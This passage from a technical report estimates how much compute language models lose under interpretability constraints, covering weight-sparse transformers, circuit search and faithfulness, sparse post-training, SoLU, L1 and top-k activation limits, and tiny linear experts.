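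To measure the penalty of a constraint, a researcher produces separate sets of valleys for constrained and unconstrained models. If the best constrained model at 8 × 10^19 FLOPs has a loss of 2.75, and unconstrained models first reach that loss at 4 × 10^19, the penalty is a factor of 2 in compute. The calculation does not use E or g. If no budget matches exactly, the researcher interpolates between neighbouring budgets, which is much safer than extrapolating beyond the tested range. Training the constrained models at larger budgets also shows whether they catch up with the baseline, and how much compute that takes.

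Varying the model size matters because a poor split of compute between parameters and tokens can be mistaken for the effect of a constraint. Gopher, an earlier language model, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute to train 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. Neither model had an interpretability constraint, but the rounded 2022 law predicts that Gopher's loss is about 0.06 nats higher. On the compute-optimal curve, reaching the lower loss takes nearly four times as much compute as reaching the higher one. If a constraint changes the best model size, comparing both models at the baseline's best size counts a similar mismatch as part of the constraint's effect.

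The method takes a lot of compute because it needs several training runs at every compute budget for both kinds of model. It also depends on tuning both equally carefully. For models with sparse weights, the researcher has to decide whether to count multiplications by zero towards the budget. The 6ND estimate includes every weight, while counting only the nonzero ones assumes hardware that can skip the rest.

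### Why benchmark accuracy needs different handling

In principle, a researcher can apply the same method to a benchmark score by finding the compute budget at which unconstrained models match the constrained model's score. This works only where scores rise steadily with compute, and on many benchmarks they stay flat over long ranges of low and high compute.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, random guessing scores 25%, and GPT-2 scored only 32.4%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. A constraint that took a model from 90.2% back to 86.4% would lower the score by only 3.8 points, but it would more than double the distance to the ceiling, from 2.8 points to 6.6. Near the chance level, even a severe constraint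 may have no visible effect, because the baseline model has hardly any ability to lose.

One remedy is to rescale the score so that guessing counts as 0 and the ceiling as 1. GPT-2's 32.4% then becomes about 0.11. This makes the numbers easier to interpret but doesn't remove the noise. On a 1,000-question test, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Where the curve is flat, an error of that size can correspond to a large range of compute.

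*Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) shows that a real difference in loss may not show up in benchmark scores. It compares two 130-million-parameter models trained with different optimizers, whose validation losses differed by 0.017 nats. On the illustrative curve above, a gap of that size at a loss of 2.70 would correspond to a difference of about 11% in compute. But each model scored higher than the other on some of the seven benchmark tasks, and their average scores were 41.7% and 42.0%. Models of this size score close to chance on several of the tasks. A researcher who tested a constraint only on such benchmarks could easily conclude that it did not reduce performance.

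Contaminated tests, whose questions or answers appear in the training data, cause a different error. A model can answer them from memory, so the score reflects recall as well as ability. If a constraint mainly reduces memorization, the drop in accuracy overstates the loss of ability on new questions. If both models have memorized the answers, the measured gap may instead be too small. Questions written after the training data were collected avoid the problem until developers train on them.

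For small models, loss is usually the more sensitive measure. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from eight models and five benchmarks. All seven models trained with the paper's methods had better average accuracy than the baseline, but the rankings by loss and accuracy differed. The paper relies mainly on loss and uses the benchmarks as supporting evidence.

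### Equal loss does not guarantee equal ability

Loss is an average over many kinds of text, and two models can reach the same average in different ways. *Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method based on this fact. Each source of pretraining data, such as web pages, mathematics or code, has its own ideal set of weights. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, and the resulting weights may be far from the ideal for any one source. The Nexus method favours solutions where the separate ideals are close together. At each step, it updates the weights slightly on several sources in turn, then passes the total change to an ordinary optimizer in place of the gradient.

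For a simplified version of the problem, the researchers prove that the expected loss on a new task exceeds the training loss by an amount proportional to the spread of these ideals. Two models with equal training loss can therefore perform differently on new tasks. In experiments with models of up to 3 billion parameters, Nexus barely changed the pretraining loss but improved results on other measures. The largest model's accuracy rose by 15% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 4% on HumanEval, a programming test. Its loss on text unlike the training data fell by only 0.012 nats.

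Other changes to training have similar effects. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero during training. Some of these models had similar pretraining losses but performed differently on later tasks, and the setting with the lowest loss did not always perform best on those tasks. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), a standard transformer had a slightly lower training loss than a redesigned one called Keel, but Keel did better on downstream tasks.

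Although none of these changes was an interpretability constraint, such constraints also alter the weights or the architecture, so a constrained model could be better or worse at particular tasks than its loss suggests. A compute penalty calculated from loss applies to predicting text, and the penalty for solving mathematics problems may differ.

The later stages of training can widen the difference. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3, whose pretraining losses were all between 0.902 and 0.904. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that much of o3's lead over GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning. A constrained model that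 matches its baseline's pretraining loss might still gain more or less than the baseline from reinforcement learning. Finding out requires giving both models the same reinforcement learning and testing them again.

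## Sparse weights

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and most neurons are polysemantic. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes an attempt to train a network with many more neurons but only a few dozen connections for each. Spreading a concept over many neurons takes many weights, so a model in which nearly all weights must be zero should do better by keeping each concept in a few neurons.

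Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers with sparse weights on Python code. These models were much easier to interpret than dense ones, but they needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to reach the same capability.

### Training with few nonzero weights

Most of the models had eight layers and a residual stream with 2,048 dimensions. The training text was 35 billion tokens of Python generated by OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o base models, including 10 billion tokens of especially simple and repetitive code.

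After each training step, the program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a matrix has four weights, which are 0.9, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.05 after one step, and the limit is two nonzero weights. The program keeps 0.9 and −0.4. A zeroed weight can return later. If the next step moves the third weight from 0 to 0.5, the program keeps it and zeroes the −0.4. Training therefore determines which connections exist as well as how strong they are.

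The model starts dense, and the share of nonzero weights falls linearly over the first half of training, to as little as one in 1,000. For the largest and sparsest models, a slower decline over the first 80% of training worked better. The researchers also limited activations, though less severely, by keeping only the quarter with the largest absolute values at several points in each layer. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between loss and circuit size, but too much made it worse.

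One part of the model stays dense, a table that stores, for every pair of tokens, how much the first raises or lowers the chance that the second comes next. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, roughly ten times the number of nonzero weights in an eight-layer model of this width when one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The table is easy to read, and it lowers the loss because the sparse weights no longer have to encode common pairs.

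### Finding the circuit for a task

To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks, most of which require a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the right quotation mark, and another is to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or part of the model, that can still do the task.

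The search works on nodes, such as single neurons, single channels inside an attention head, and the points where a layer reads from the residual stream or writes to it. Each node gets an adjustable number and stays in the model while that number is above zero. When the search removes a node, it fixes the node's output at its average over the training data. The node then carries no information about the current text but keeps its usual level. The model's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the nodes' numbers, to minimize

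task loss + c × number of nodes kept,

where c is the price of keeping a node. A switch between on and off has no slope for training to follow, so the program uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. At the end, it looks for the number of nodes that exactly reaches a fixed task loss.

The search results depend heavily on the settings, so the researchers ran the search 256 times for each model on each task, or 5,120 times to measure one model on all 20 tasks. The figure of 100 to 1,000 excludes these runs because it covers only training and inference.

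In the circuit for quotation marks, two neurons in the first MLP layer detect a quotation mark and record its type. An attention head in a later layer then copies the type from the opening mark to the end of the string. OpenAI reports that these few connections are enough to do the task, and that deleting them makes the model fail at it.

Circuits for harder tasks are messier. The circuit that counts nested brackets has six main channels with 283 connections to the rest of the circuit. Another 59 nodes contribute 1,217 connections that the researchers left out of their explanation. Across the tasks, the circuits were still about 16 times smaller than the circuits that the same search found in dense models of equal pretraining loss.

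### What improves the trade-off

Removing more weights from a model of fixed total size makes its circuits smaller and its loss higher. This moves the model along the capability-interpretability frontier without improving the frontier. Increasing the total number of parameters improves the frontier even if the number of nonzero weights stays the same, since the model then has more places to put them. But the hardware also multiplies by the added zeros, so doubling the total parameters doubles the compute per token.

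Training for longer is a less useful remedy. Gao and colleagues found that more training tokens lowered the loss but generally enlarged the circuits, so a developer who trains a sparse model for longer to match a dense baseline loses some interpretability. Anyone who reports an equivalent-compute figure for a sparse model should also report circuit size, measured on the same trained model.

The shape of the frontier also depends on how researchers measure interpretability. Measured by circuit size, models with fewer nonzero weights are more interpretable. Gao and colleagues also forced every node in a circuit to take one of only two values, because a node that is simply on or off is easier to explain than one whose exact value matters. The results were noisy, but circuits generally worked better under this restriction in models with more nonzero weights.

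All of this evidence comes from small models. The researchers have not yet found a way to scale past tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the models interpretable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists unstable training as another limitation of the method.

### Where the extra compute goes

Gao and colleagues don't give a separate number for each source of the penalty, but a rough calculation can illustrate the size of the main one. An eight-layer model of width 2,048 has about 400 million weights in its attention and MLP layers. If one in 1,000 is nonzero, only 400,000 affect the output, yet ordinary hardware performs all 400 million multiplications for every token. If a dense model needed 4 million weights to predict text equally well, the sparse model would use 100 times as much compute, and if the dense model needed only 400,000, the sparse model would use 1,000 times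 as much.

A chip could skip the zeros only by not using its fastest circuits. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on its tensor cores, which multiply large, regular blocks of numbers. Its general-purpose cores can pick out scattered weights but perform only about 60 trillion, or one-sixteenth as many. Skipping zeros can therefore be faster only if fewer than about one weight in 16 is nonzero. In practice, the researchers found the general-purpose cores faster only when fewer than 1% of weights were nonzero. With one nonzero weight in 1,000, these cores would do a thousandth of the work at a sixteenth of the speed, so inference could ideally become about 60 times faster. That would reduce a 1,000-fold penalty to roughly 16-fold.

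Training is harder to speed up. Of the roughly six FLOPs per weight per token, two go to the forward pass, two to passing the error back through the layers, and two to working out how each weight should change. Sparse weights reduce the compute needed for the first two parts, but the third multiplies two dense matrices. Even if the first two took no compute, training would still need a third as much as it does with dense weights. The program immediately resets most of the updated weights to zero, but it uses their updates to determine which weights have become large enough to keep. Gao and colleagues think that an approximation could avoid most of this work, or that the program could spread it over many training steps.

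Several smaller costs also come from the current training method:

| Source of the cost | Possible remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting entries to find the largest | Search for a cutoff value instead | Much faster |
| Starting dense and removing weights slowly | Remove most of them in the first few steps | Similar final loss |
| Running averages that the optimizer keeps for every weight | Keep only the most important ones | Noticeably worse training |
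| Dead neurons, which take up compute but contribute nothing | Restart them with new weights | Proposed, not yet shown to work |
| Inefficient search for the best set of weights to keep | A better search method | One alternative gave slightly higher loss |

Better engineering could remove the slow sorting and the long dense phase, and probably much of the waste from dead neurons. Part of the 100-to-1,000-fold penalty exists because the team left many faster routines out of its training runs to keep the code easier to change between experiments.

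Another part of the inefficiency looks permanent. If any input may connect to any output, a chip needs extra wiring to bring each weight to the right place, and that wiring takes up space that a dense chip uses for arithmetic. Gao and colleagues conclude that models with scattered zeros can never match dense ones in hardware efficiency. Leo Gao, the lead researcher, says in a post announcing the work that the method will probably never be used to pretrain frontier models directly. The main hope is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3.

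### Bridges to dense models

A sparse model would be more useful if it explained a dense model that people already use. Gao and colleagues put a bridge at each layer, with one half translating in each direction. The sparse model trains on ordinary text prediction plus three further goals:

- A translated activation should match the one in the other model.
- If the dense model processes a text up to some layer and the sparse model finishes the job, the prediction should match the dense model's.
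- The same should hold when the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes.

In one test, the researchers found a channel in a four-layer sparse model that records whether a string opened with a single or double quotation mark. They gave the models a string that opened with a double mark, set the channel to its value for a single mark, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

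Bridges save compute at deployment, because users can keep running the dense model while researchers study the sparse one. But their extra training objectives add compute, since each training step must run a mixed model for every layer where one model can take over from the other. Gao and colleagues suggest saving compute by training a bridged model only on a narrow set of important texts, such as those involving deception or refusals. A developer would then spend compute on explaining one kind of behaviour instead of the whole model.

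Without bridges, a sparse model may be a poor guide to a dense one. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers with 416 million parameters to predict the next step in simple formal proofs, and compared circuits in dense models with those in models where 75% of the weights were zero. The circuits' connections overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than by chance. Their attention heads seemed to overlap much more, but this overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke ties between equally scored heads at random.

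### Do the circuits show what the model really does?

A circuit is faithful if it does a task in the same way as the full model. A small circuit that performs well isn't necessarily faithful, because the search may find a combination of nodes that happens to work once the rest of the model is removed.

An independent replication in 2026 tested this on three tasks with models trained on simple English stories, and measured circuit size by counting nodes. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same task loss when choosing between "he" and "she" and on a harder pronoun task. When predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was less than on the pronoun tasks. The circuits also looked interpretable.

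The replication then found several signs that they were not faithful:

- **A nonsense task.** The search had to find a circuit that answers "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. It reached over 95% accuracy with about 30 nodes. The real pronoun task took about 10, so the search does respond to what the model has learned, but it can also produce behaviour that the model never had.
- **Missing attention.** In the full model, an attention head looked back at the name to choose the pronoun. In the circuit, the same head attended equally to every token. It still worked because the remaining nodes responded almost only to names.
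- **Changed roles.** One node detected questions in the circuit but not in the full model.
- **Different generalization.** In the harder pronoun task, a sentence mentions two people, and the pronoun must match the first. The search saw only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender. Many of the circuits were almost always wrong there.

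The replication set the activations of removed nodes to zero, rather than to their average, because this made the circuits smaller. Its author later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though they would have required about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. So some of these problems may be milder in the original work. The author also blames the search method and does not conclude that sparse training has failed.

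Gao and colleagues have some evidence that their circuits describe the full model. The bracket circuit averages a signal over the whole text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full sparse model made those mistakes, and so did dense models of similar capability. This is stronger evidence than a low task loss, because it tests a prediction outside the data used for the search. But it concerns only one circuit, and the researchers acknowledge that their circuits don't meet the strictest tests of faithfulness.

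If a more faithful search enlarged circuits more in sparse models than in dense models, the 16-fold advantage would shrink, but the compute penalty would stay the same.

### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study single weights instead of searching for circuits. They set one weight to zero, leave the rest of the model intact, and record where in a large sample of text the predictions change. A language model then tries to describe those places with short rules written as Python functions.

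To test a rule, the researchers remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. For a good rule, keeping the weight there recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only where the rule does not apply recovers at most 25%. The rule may apply to no more than half of the tokens, since a rule that covered everything would pass without explaining anything. For one weight in the sparse code model, the rule was that the token is "import" or "from". Restoring the weight at those tokens recovered all of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered none.

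The researchers sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of four models. Two of the models came from the replication on stories, and Pythia-70m is an ordinary small language model. The table gives the share of weights whose rule passed on one sample of new text and, in a stricter test, on ten.

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model of Gao and colleagues | 35.3% | 15.0% |
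| Sparse story model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract of the workshop version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports the rates for one sample, which are 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. The stricter test lowers all of these rates but increases the ratio of sparse to dense rates. Changing the language model that wrote the rules shifted absolute rates by up to about 30 percentage points but never changed the ranking of the four models.

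The replication's main objection does not apply to these results, because removing one weight from an otherwise complete model cannot create a new circuit. The results also cover the whole range of the training text instead of 20 chosen tasks. But a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes, and most rules depend on only one to three neighbouring tokens. Even in the best case, 85% of the sampled nonzero weights failed the stricter test. Sparse training seems to make individual weights more meaningful, but it is still unclear whether the published circuits combine them correctly.

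### Making an existing model sparse

Developers can avoid training a sparse model from scratch by adding the constraint to a finished one. The best results so far limit attention instead of weights. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, put a gate on every attention edge, which is a link through which one token reads from another within a single head. They then trained the model further to

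minimize the number of open gates, subject to loss ≤ target.

The program automatically puts more emphasis on closing gates while the loss is below the target, and more on accuracy when the loss rises above it.

Further training reduced GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to 0.22% of its attention edges and OLMo-7B to 0.44%. GPT-2 started at a loss of 3.48 nats with a target of 3.50, and OLMo-7B started at 2.25 with a target of 2.29. Both finished within 0.01 nats of their targets. The training took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 days for OLMo-7B on a single H100.

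On four kinds of task, circuits in the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer attention heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges than circuits in the original models to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. In a separate test of copying a sequence of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads, compared with 61 for the original.

OLMo's loss increases from 2.25 to 2.29 nats, which is not negligible, although the paper describes the original loss as retained. With the Chinchilla values, this increase corresponds to a compute penalty of about 1.6, and GPT-2's increase of 0.02 nats corresponds to about 1.07. These conversions are rough because neither model was trained on the data behind the scaling law. The baselines are also the original models without the extra training, 1.2 million steps for GPT-2 and 400,000 for OLMo, which might have improved them.

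Draye and colleagues made the fairer comparison in a preliminary experiment with Llama 3.2 1B. They trained a dense and a sparse version on 5 billion further tokens, using texts of up to 8,192 tokens. The sparse version kept about 0.4% of its attention edges and had a similar loss. On two tests of finding a fact in a long text, it scored 91.9% and 92.2%, against 91.8% and 92.5% for the dense version.

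The sparse model's circuits differ from the original's, however. The two versions of GPT-2 shared only 40–50% of their most important heads and 5–10% of their attention edges, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. A developer would have to deploy the sparse version for its circuits to explain the outputs users get. The MLP layers also remain dense, so the method simplifies how information moves between tokens but not how each token is processed.

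*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces each dense weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. Each column of A uses only a few inputs, and the matching row of B affects only a few outputs, so researchers can study or remove each pair as a small unit. The method chooses A and B so that their product gives nearly the same outputs as W on a sample of text.

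One team replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 with factors that have 26.77 million nonzero entries, about 68% fewer than the originals. Errors built up from layer to layer, and the loss was 3.90. Further training of the nonzero entries reduced it to 3.44. The team also trained an equally sparse model from scratch with the method of Gao and colleagues, and its loss was 3.45. Training from scratch used 2.884 billion tokens, 140 times the 20.6 million used for the conversion.

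That ratio overstates the saving in total compute, because the converted model also benefits from everything GPT-2 learned in its original training. Someone who already has a trained model, though, doesn't need to repeat that training. The converted model's circuits worked at least as well as those of the model trained from scratch. The two models were comparable on two of four tasks. On the other two, removing the supposed circuit from the model trained from scratch did little or no harm, so the circuit was not necessary. Yan and colleagues also applied the method to Qwen3.5-27B, a far larger model, but replaced only one of its matrices. A sparsity of 68% is a much looser constraint than the 99.9% of the sparsest models trained from scratch.

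Removing weights from a finished model doesn't always simplify it. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) pruned image classifiers until 70% or 90% of their weights were zero. The number of weights in the circuits for recognizing a class of images fell by factors of about 3 and 9, but the number in the whole model fell by factors of about 3 and 10, so the circuits made up no smaller a share of the remaining weights. At matched fidelity, they were slightly larger than in the dense model. Removing most of a model's connections lowers any count of connections, so a smaller circuit is good evidence of simpler computation only if it shrinks by more than the model does or also has fewer nodes. The replication found fewer nodes for two of its three tasks.

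## Sparse activations and activation functions that favour single-meaning neurons

Developers can restrict activations instead of weights, hoping that each neuron will represent one concept. Estimates of how much this reduces performance vary widely. Some models with very sparse activations predict text as well as their baselines, while one constrained model with 24 layers predicts it worse than an ordinary model with eight.

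### SoLU

An activation function determines what a neuron passes on after adding up its inputs. Many transformers use GeLU, which is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x) and treats each neuron separately. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic replaced it with a function that makes neurons compete:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

Here x is the list of inputs to all the neurons in a layer. The softmax raises e to the power of each entry and divides each result by their sum, so its outputs add up to 1. For the list (4, 0, 0, 0), the powers are 54.6, 1, 1 and 1. The first neuron's share is 54.6/57.6, or 0.95, and its output is 4 × 0.95 = 3.8.

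| Input | SoLU output |
|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

A neuron that is strongly active on its own keeps nearly all of its value. When two neurons are strongly active, each loses half its value and the weak ones fall almost to zero. A signal spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size. Training should therefore favour features represented by a single neuron.

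SoLU on its own made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller, and the penalty was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues then added LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the activations and divides by their standard deviation, after SoLU, and the measured penalty disappeared. From one layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters), the SoLU models performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size, and the losses mostly differed by no more than 0.01 nats. SoLU slowed training by less than 1%. Performance on some tasks still changed, improving on arithmetic and falling on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge.

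To measure interpretability, evaluators looked at passages where a neuron was strongly active, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. The share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60% in models with up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the 64-layer model. The evaluators saw 60 neurons from each model, so the nine-point difference is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

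### How LayerNorm hides part of the cost

LayerNorm ignores the overall size of a list. If every entry doubles, the average and the standard deviation double too, and the result stays the same. The softmax divides every neuron's value by the same sum, so LayerNorm cancels that division:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · e^x / sum of e^x) = LN(x · e^x).

Suppose a layer has eight neurons. One feature produces (4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and another produces (2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0). Both lists have a geometric length of 4. SoLU reduces the concentrated feature's length only to 3.5, but it reduces each 2 in the spread-out feature to 0.44, which brings that feature's length down to 0.9. LayerNorm then turns the concentrated feature into one entry of 2.6 and seven of −0.4, and the spread-out feature into four entries of 1 and four of −1. Both now have a length of 2.8. The rest of the network therefore receives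 the spread-out feature at full strength, but the evaluators read the activations before LayerNorm, where that feature is barely visible.

Some competition remains because of the factor e^x. If one neuron has an input of 4 and four others have inputs of 2, SoLU widens the ratio between them from 2:1 to about 15:1, and rescaling all the outputs together cannot undo that. Elhage and colleagues therefore suspect that, in their models, features aligned with single neurons dominate whenever they are present, and that features spread across neurons take effect mainly when no aligned feature is active.

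They found some evidence for this in a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right". One researcher sorted about a thousand examples by hand and found that weak activations were much more often unrelated to those words after LayerNorm than before it. The test was informal, and the researcher knew whether each example came from before or after LayerNorm.

The hidden features are a form of leakage. The near-zero performance loss was measured on the whole network, including these features, while the 60% figure covers only strong activations before LayerNorm. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their interpretability measure, because a neuron can have one meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active. The original shortfall of 30–50% is probably closer to the performance loss from actually suppressing spread-out features, although some of it may have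 come from poorly scaled activations, which LayerNorm was first meant to fix.

### L1 penalties

Developers can make activations sparse more directly by adding an L1 penalty to the training objective:

cross-entropy loss + λ × average absolute activation.

*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) applied this penalty to the MLP neurons of models with 1.5 billion parameters, each trained on about 30 billion tokens. The models used ReLU, which produces exact zeros, instead of the smoother SiLU common in recent models.

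| Activation function | λ | Active neurons per layer, out of 5,632 | Loss (nats) | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 0 | 5,632 | 2.240 | 47.1% |
| ReLU | 0 | 911 | 2.255 | 46.4% |
| ReLU | 0.00002 | 29 | 2.297 | 46.2% |

The penalty reduced the average number of active neurons from 911 to 29, or 0.5% of the layer. Cetin and colleagues call the rise in loss negligible because it is less than 2%. With the Chinchilla values, however, the rise of 0.042 nats corresponds to a compute penalty of about 1.6. Compared with the SiLU model, the gap is 0.057 nats and the compute penalty is about 1.9. The SiLU comparison is fairer for a developer who would otherwise use SiLU, because switching to ReLU is part of the constraint.

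The sparse model partly makes up for this by running faster, since a program can skip the weights of inactive neurons. Cetin and colleagues wrote software that does so on ordinary graphics chips, and at this size it made training 12% faster and the forward pass 19% faster. The gains are modest because the program must still compute part of every neuron to find which are active, and attention stays dense. *Sparsing Law* (2024) reports that a 2.4-billion-parameter model with 93.5% sparsity ran 4.1 times as fast as its dense version.

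A slightly stronger penalty of λ = 0.00003 lowered average accuracy from 46.4% to 44.8%, although the main text reports essentially no drop up to that level. Accuracy also fell in a variant with a simpler MLP design, from 46.6% to 44.7%, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Dead neurons are one suspected cause of the higher loss. At the milder penalty, more than 30% of neurons were inactive for an entire training step of about a million tokens. Nudging these neurons' weights back towards random values nearly eliminated dead neurons and raised accuracy to 46.6%, but the loss stayed at 2.298. Dead neurons therefore don't seem to explain the gap in loss at this level of sparsity.

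Cetin and colleagues wanted faster models and did not test whether the 29 remaining neurons were easier to understand. They found that the number of active neurons varies widely with the text. Few neurons respond to a fragment such as "doesn", which is nearly always followed by the same text, and many respond to informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde". Some tokens activate more than ten times the average number, so anyone tracing the model's response to one of them has far more than 29 neurons to explain.

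### Top-k limits

A top-k limit keeps a fixed number of entries, k, and sets the rest to zero, so it avoids the shrinkage that L1 causes.

The cost depends on how strict the limit is and where it applies. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Q-Sparse*, limited the inputs to every weight matrix in models with 300 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that models with about 40% zeros match dense models of the same size. Their fitted scaling law is less generous:

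L = E + A(S)/N^0.10, where A(S) = 0.01 + 1.89 · e^(0.05/(1 − S)).

S is the share of zeros and N is the number of parameters. With these rounded values, a model with 40% zeros performs like a dense model nearly 30% smaller, and one with 80% zeros performs like a dense model about 85% smaller. Loss changes so little with model size that a barely visible gap in loss corresponds to a large difference in size.

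Mild sparsity can still save inference compute. For a fixed number of active weights, Wang, Ma and colleagues estimate that the best choice is a model 1.84 times as large as a dense one, with about 46% of its activations at zero. More than half of the activations are still nonzero, so this hardly makes them easier to interpret. *Spark Transformer* (2025) keeps only about 8% of MLP neurons active. It selects them with a lightweight predictor, which saves compute and, to the researchers' surprise, also gave better quality than an ordinary top-k limit at the same 8%.

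Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) designed the activation limit in *TopK Language Models* for interpretability. They kept only 64 entries of the residual stream after each layer except the last two, which stayed dense, and phased the limit in over the first 20% of training. All of the models trained on the same 20 billion tokens, and the table shows their perplexities converted into a gap in loss.

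| Width of residual stream | Layers | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, top-k | Gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 8 | 14.67 | 16.13 | 0.09 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 12.67 | 15.25 | 0.19 |
| 1,024 | 24 | 11.76 | 14.96 | 0.24 |
| 2,048 | 8 | 11.22 | 12.32 | 0.09 |
| 2,048 | 16 | 9.89 | 11.77 | 0.17 |
| 2,048 | 24 | 9.33 | 11.63 | 0.22 |

The gap grows with depth. At both widths, the constrained 24-layer model has a higher perplexity than the ordinary 8-layer model, so the constraint more than cancels the benefit of tripling the number of layers.

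With the limit, the larger model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 64% to 33%, not far above the roughly 25% expected from guessing. Its loss on Wikipedia text rose by 0.63 nats, nearly three times the rise on the validation data. Scores on several other benchmarks changed little, but on some of them, such as WinoGrande, the ordinary model was already close to chance. Takahashi and colleagues still describe the larger model's benchmark differences as a few points and conclude that the limit does not materially degrade performance.

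Relaxing the limit beyond 64 active entries narrows the gap only slightly. In the eight-layer model of width 1,024, the gap is 0.25 nats with 8 active entries, 0.09 with 64 (one in sixteen) and 0.07 with 512 (half). One possible reason is that the program keeps the largest values rather than those farthest from zero, so even the loosest limit removes most negative values. Much of the gap may come from losing the negative half of the residual stream rather than from sparsity itself.

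A wider residual stream is a better remedy. A constrained eight-layer model of width 3,072 reached a perplexity of 10.91, slightly better than the ordinary model of width 2,048. But the wider model has more parameters and uses more compute per token.

To assess interpretability, Takahashi and colleagues measured how widely each neuron's activity is spread over the vocabulary. In the early layers of the ordinary 24-layer models, a typical neuron's activity was spread as widely as if it responded equally to about 12,000 of the 32,000 tokens. In the constrained layers, the figure was between 400 and 1,100. Some of this drop is automatic, because a neuron that is usually zero cannot respond to most of the vocabulary.

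Interventions give more direct evidence. When the researchers increased the activation of a single neuron they had labelled "number", the model began to write number words, though the text stopped making sense. They also followed one neuron that responds to the word "work" through training and across nearly all the layers. These selected examples don't show what share of neurons have a single meaning.

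### Layers of many tiny experts

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, shrinks the blocks of neurons in a mixture-of-experts layer to one neuron each. The layer has 16 parallel channels, and a small gating network selects eight neurons in each, for a total of 128 per token. The output of one channel is

Σ gᵢ · wᵢ(out) · (wᵢ(in) · z),

where z is the token's vector and the sum runs over the eight selected neurons. Each of these neurons takes the dot product of z with its input weights, multiplies the result by its gate value g, and adds that multiple of its output weights to the residual stream.

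The gating network saves compute by producing two short lists of scores instead of scoring every neuron separately. Each neuron corresponds to one pair of entries, one from each list, so a channel with 10,000 neurons needs only 200 scores, 100 in each list. Across the 16 channels, 128 of 160,000 neurons are then active, or 0.08%.

The neurons have no activation function. Once the gating network has made its selection, the layer multiplies the token's vector by a single matrix, which researchers can study with ordinary linear algebra. Activation functions normally allow a network to represent more than a linear function, but here the selection step seems to be enough. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, the linear version had a perplexity of 18.2, and adding an activation function to each neuron raised it to between 20.6 and 21.1, depending on the function. Keeping the neurons linear therefore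 reduced the loss by at least 0.12 nats at this scale.

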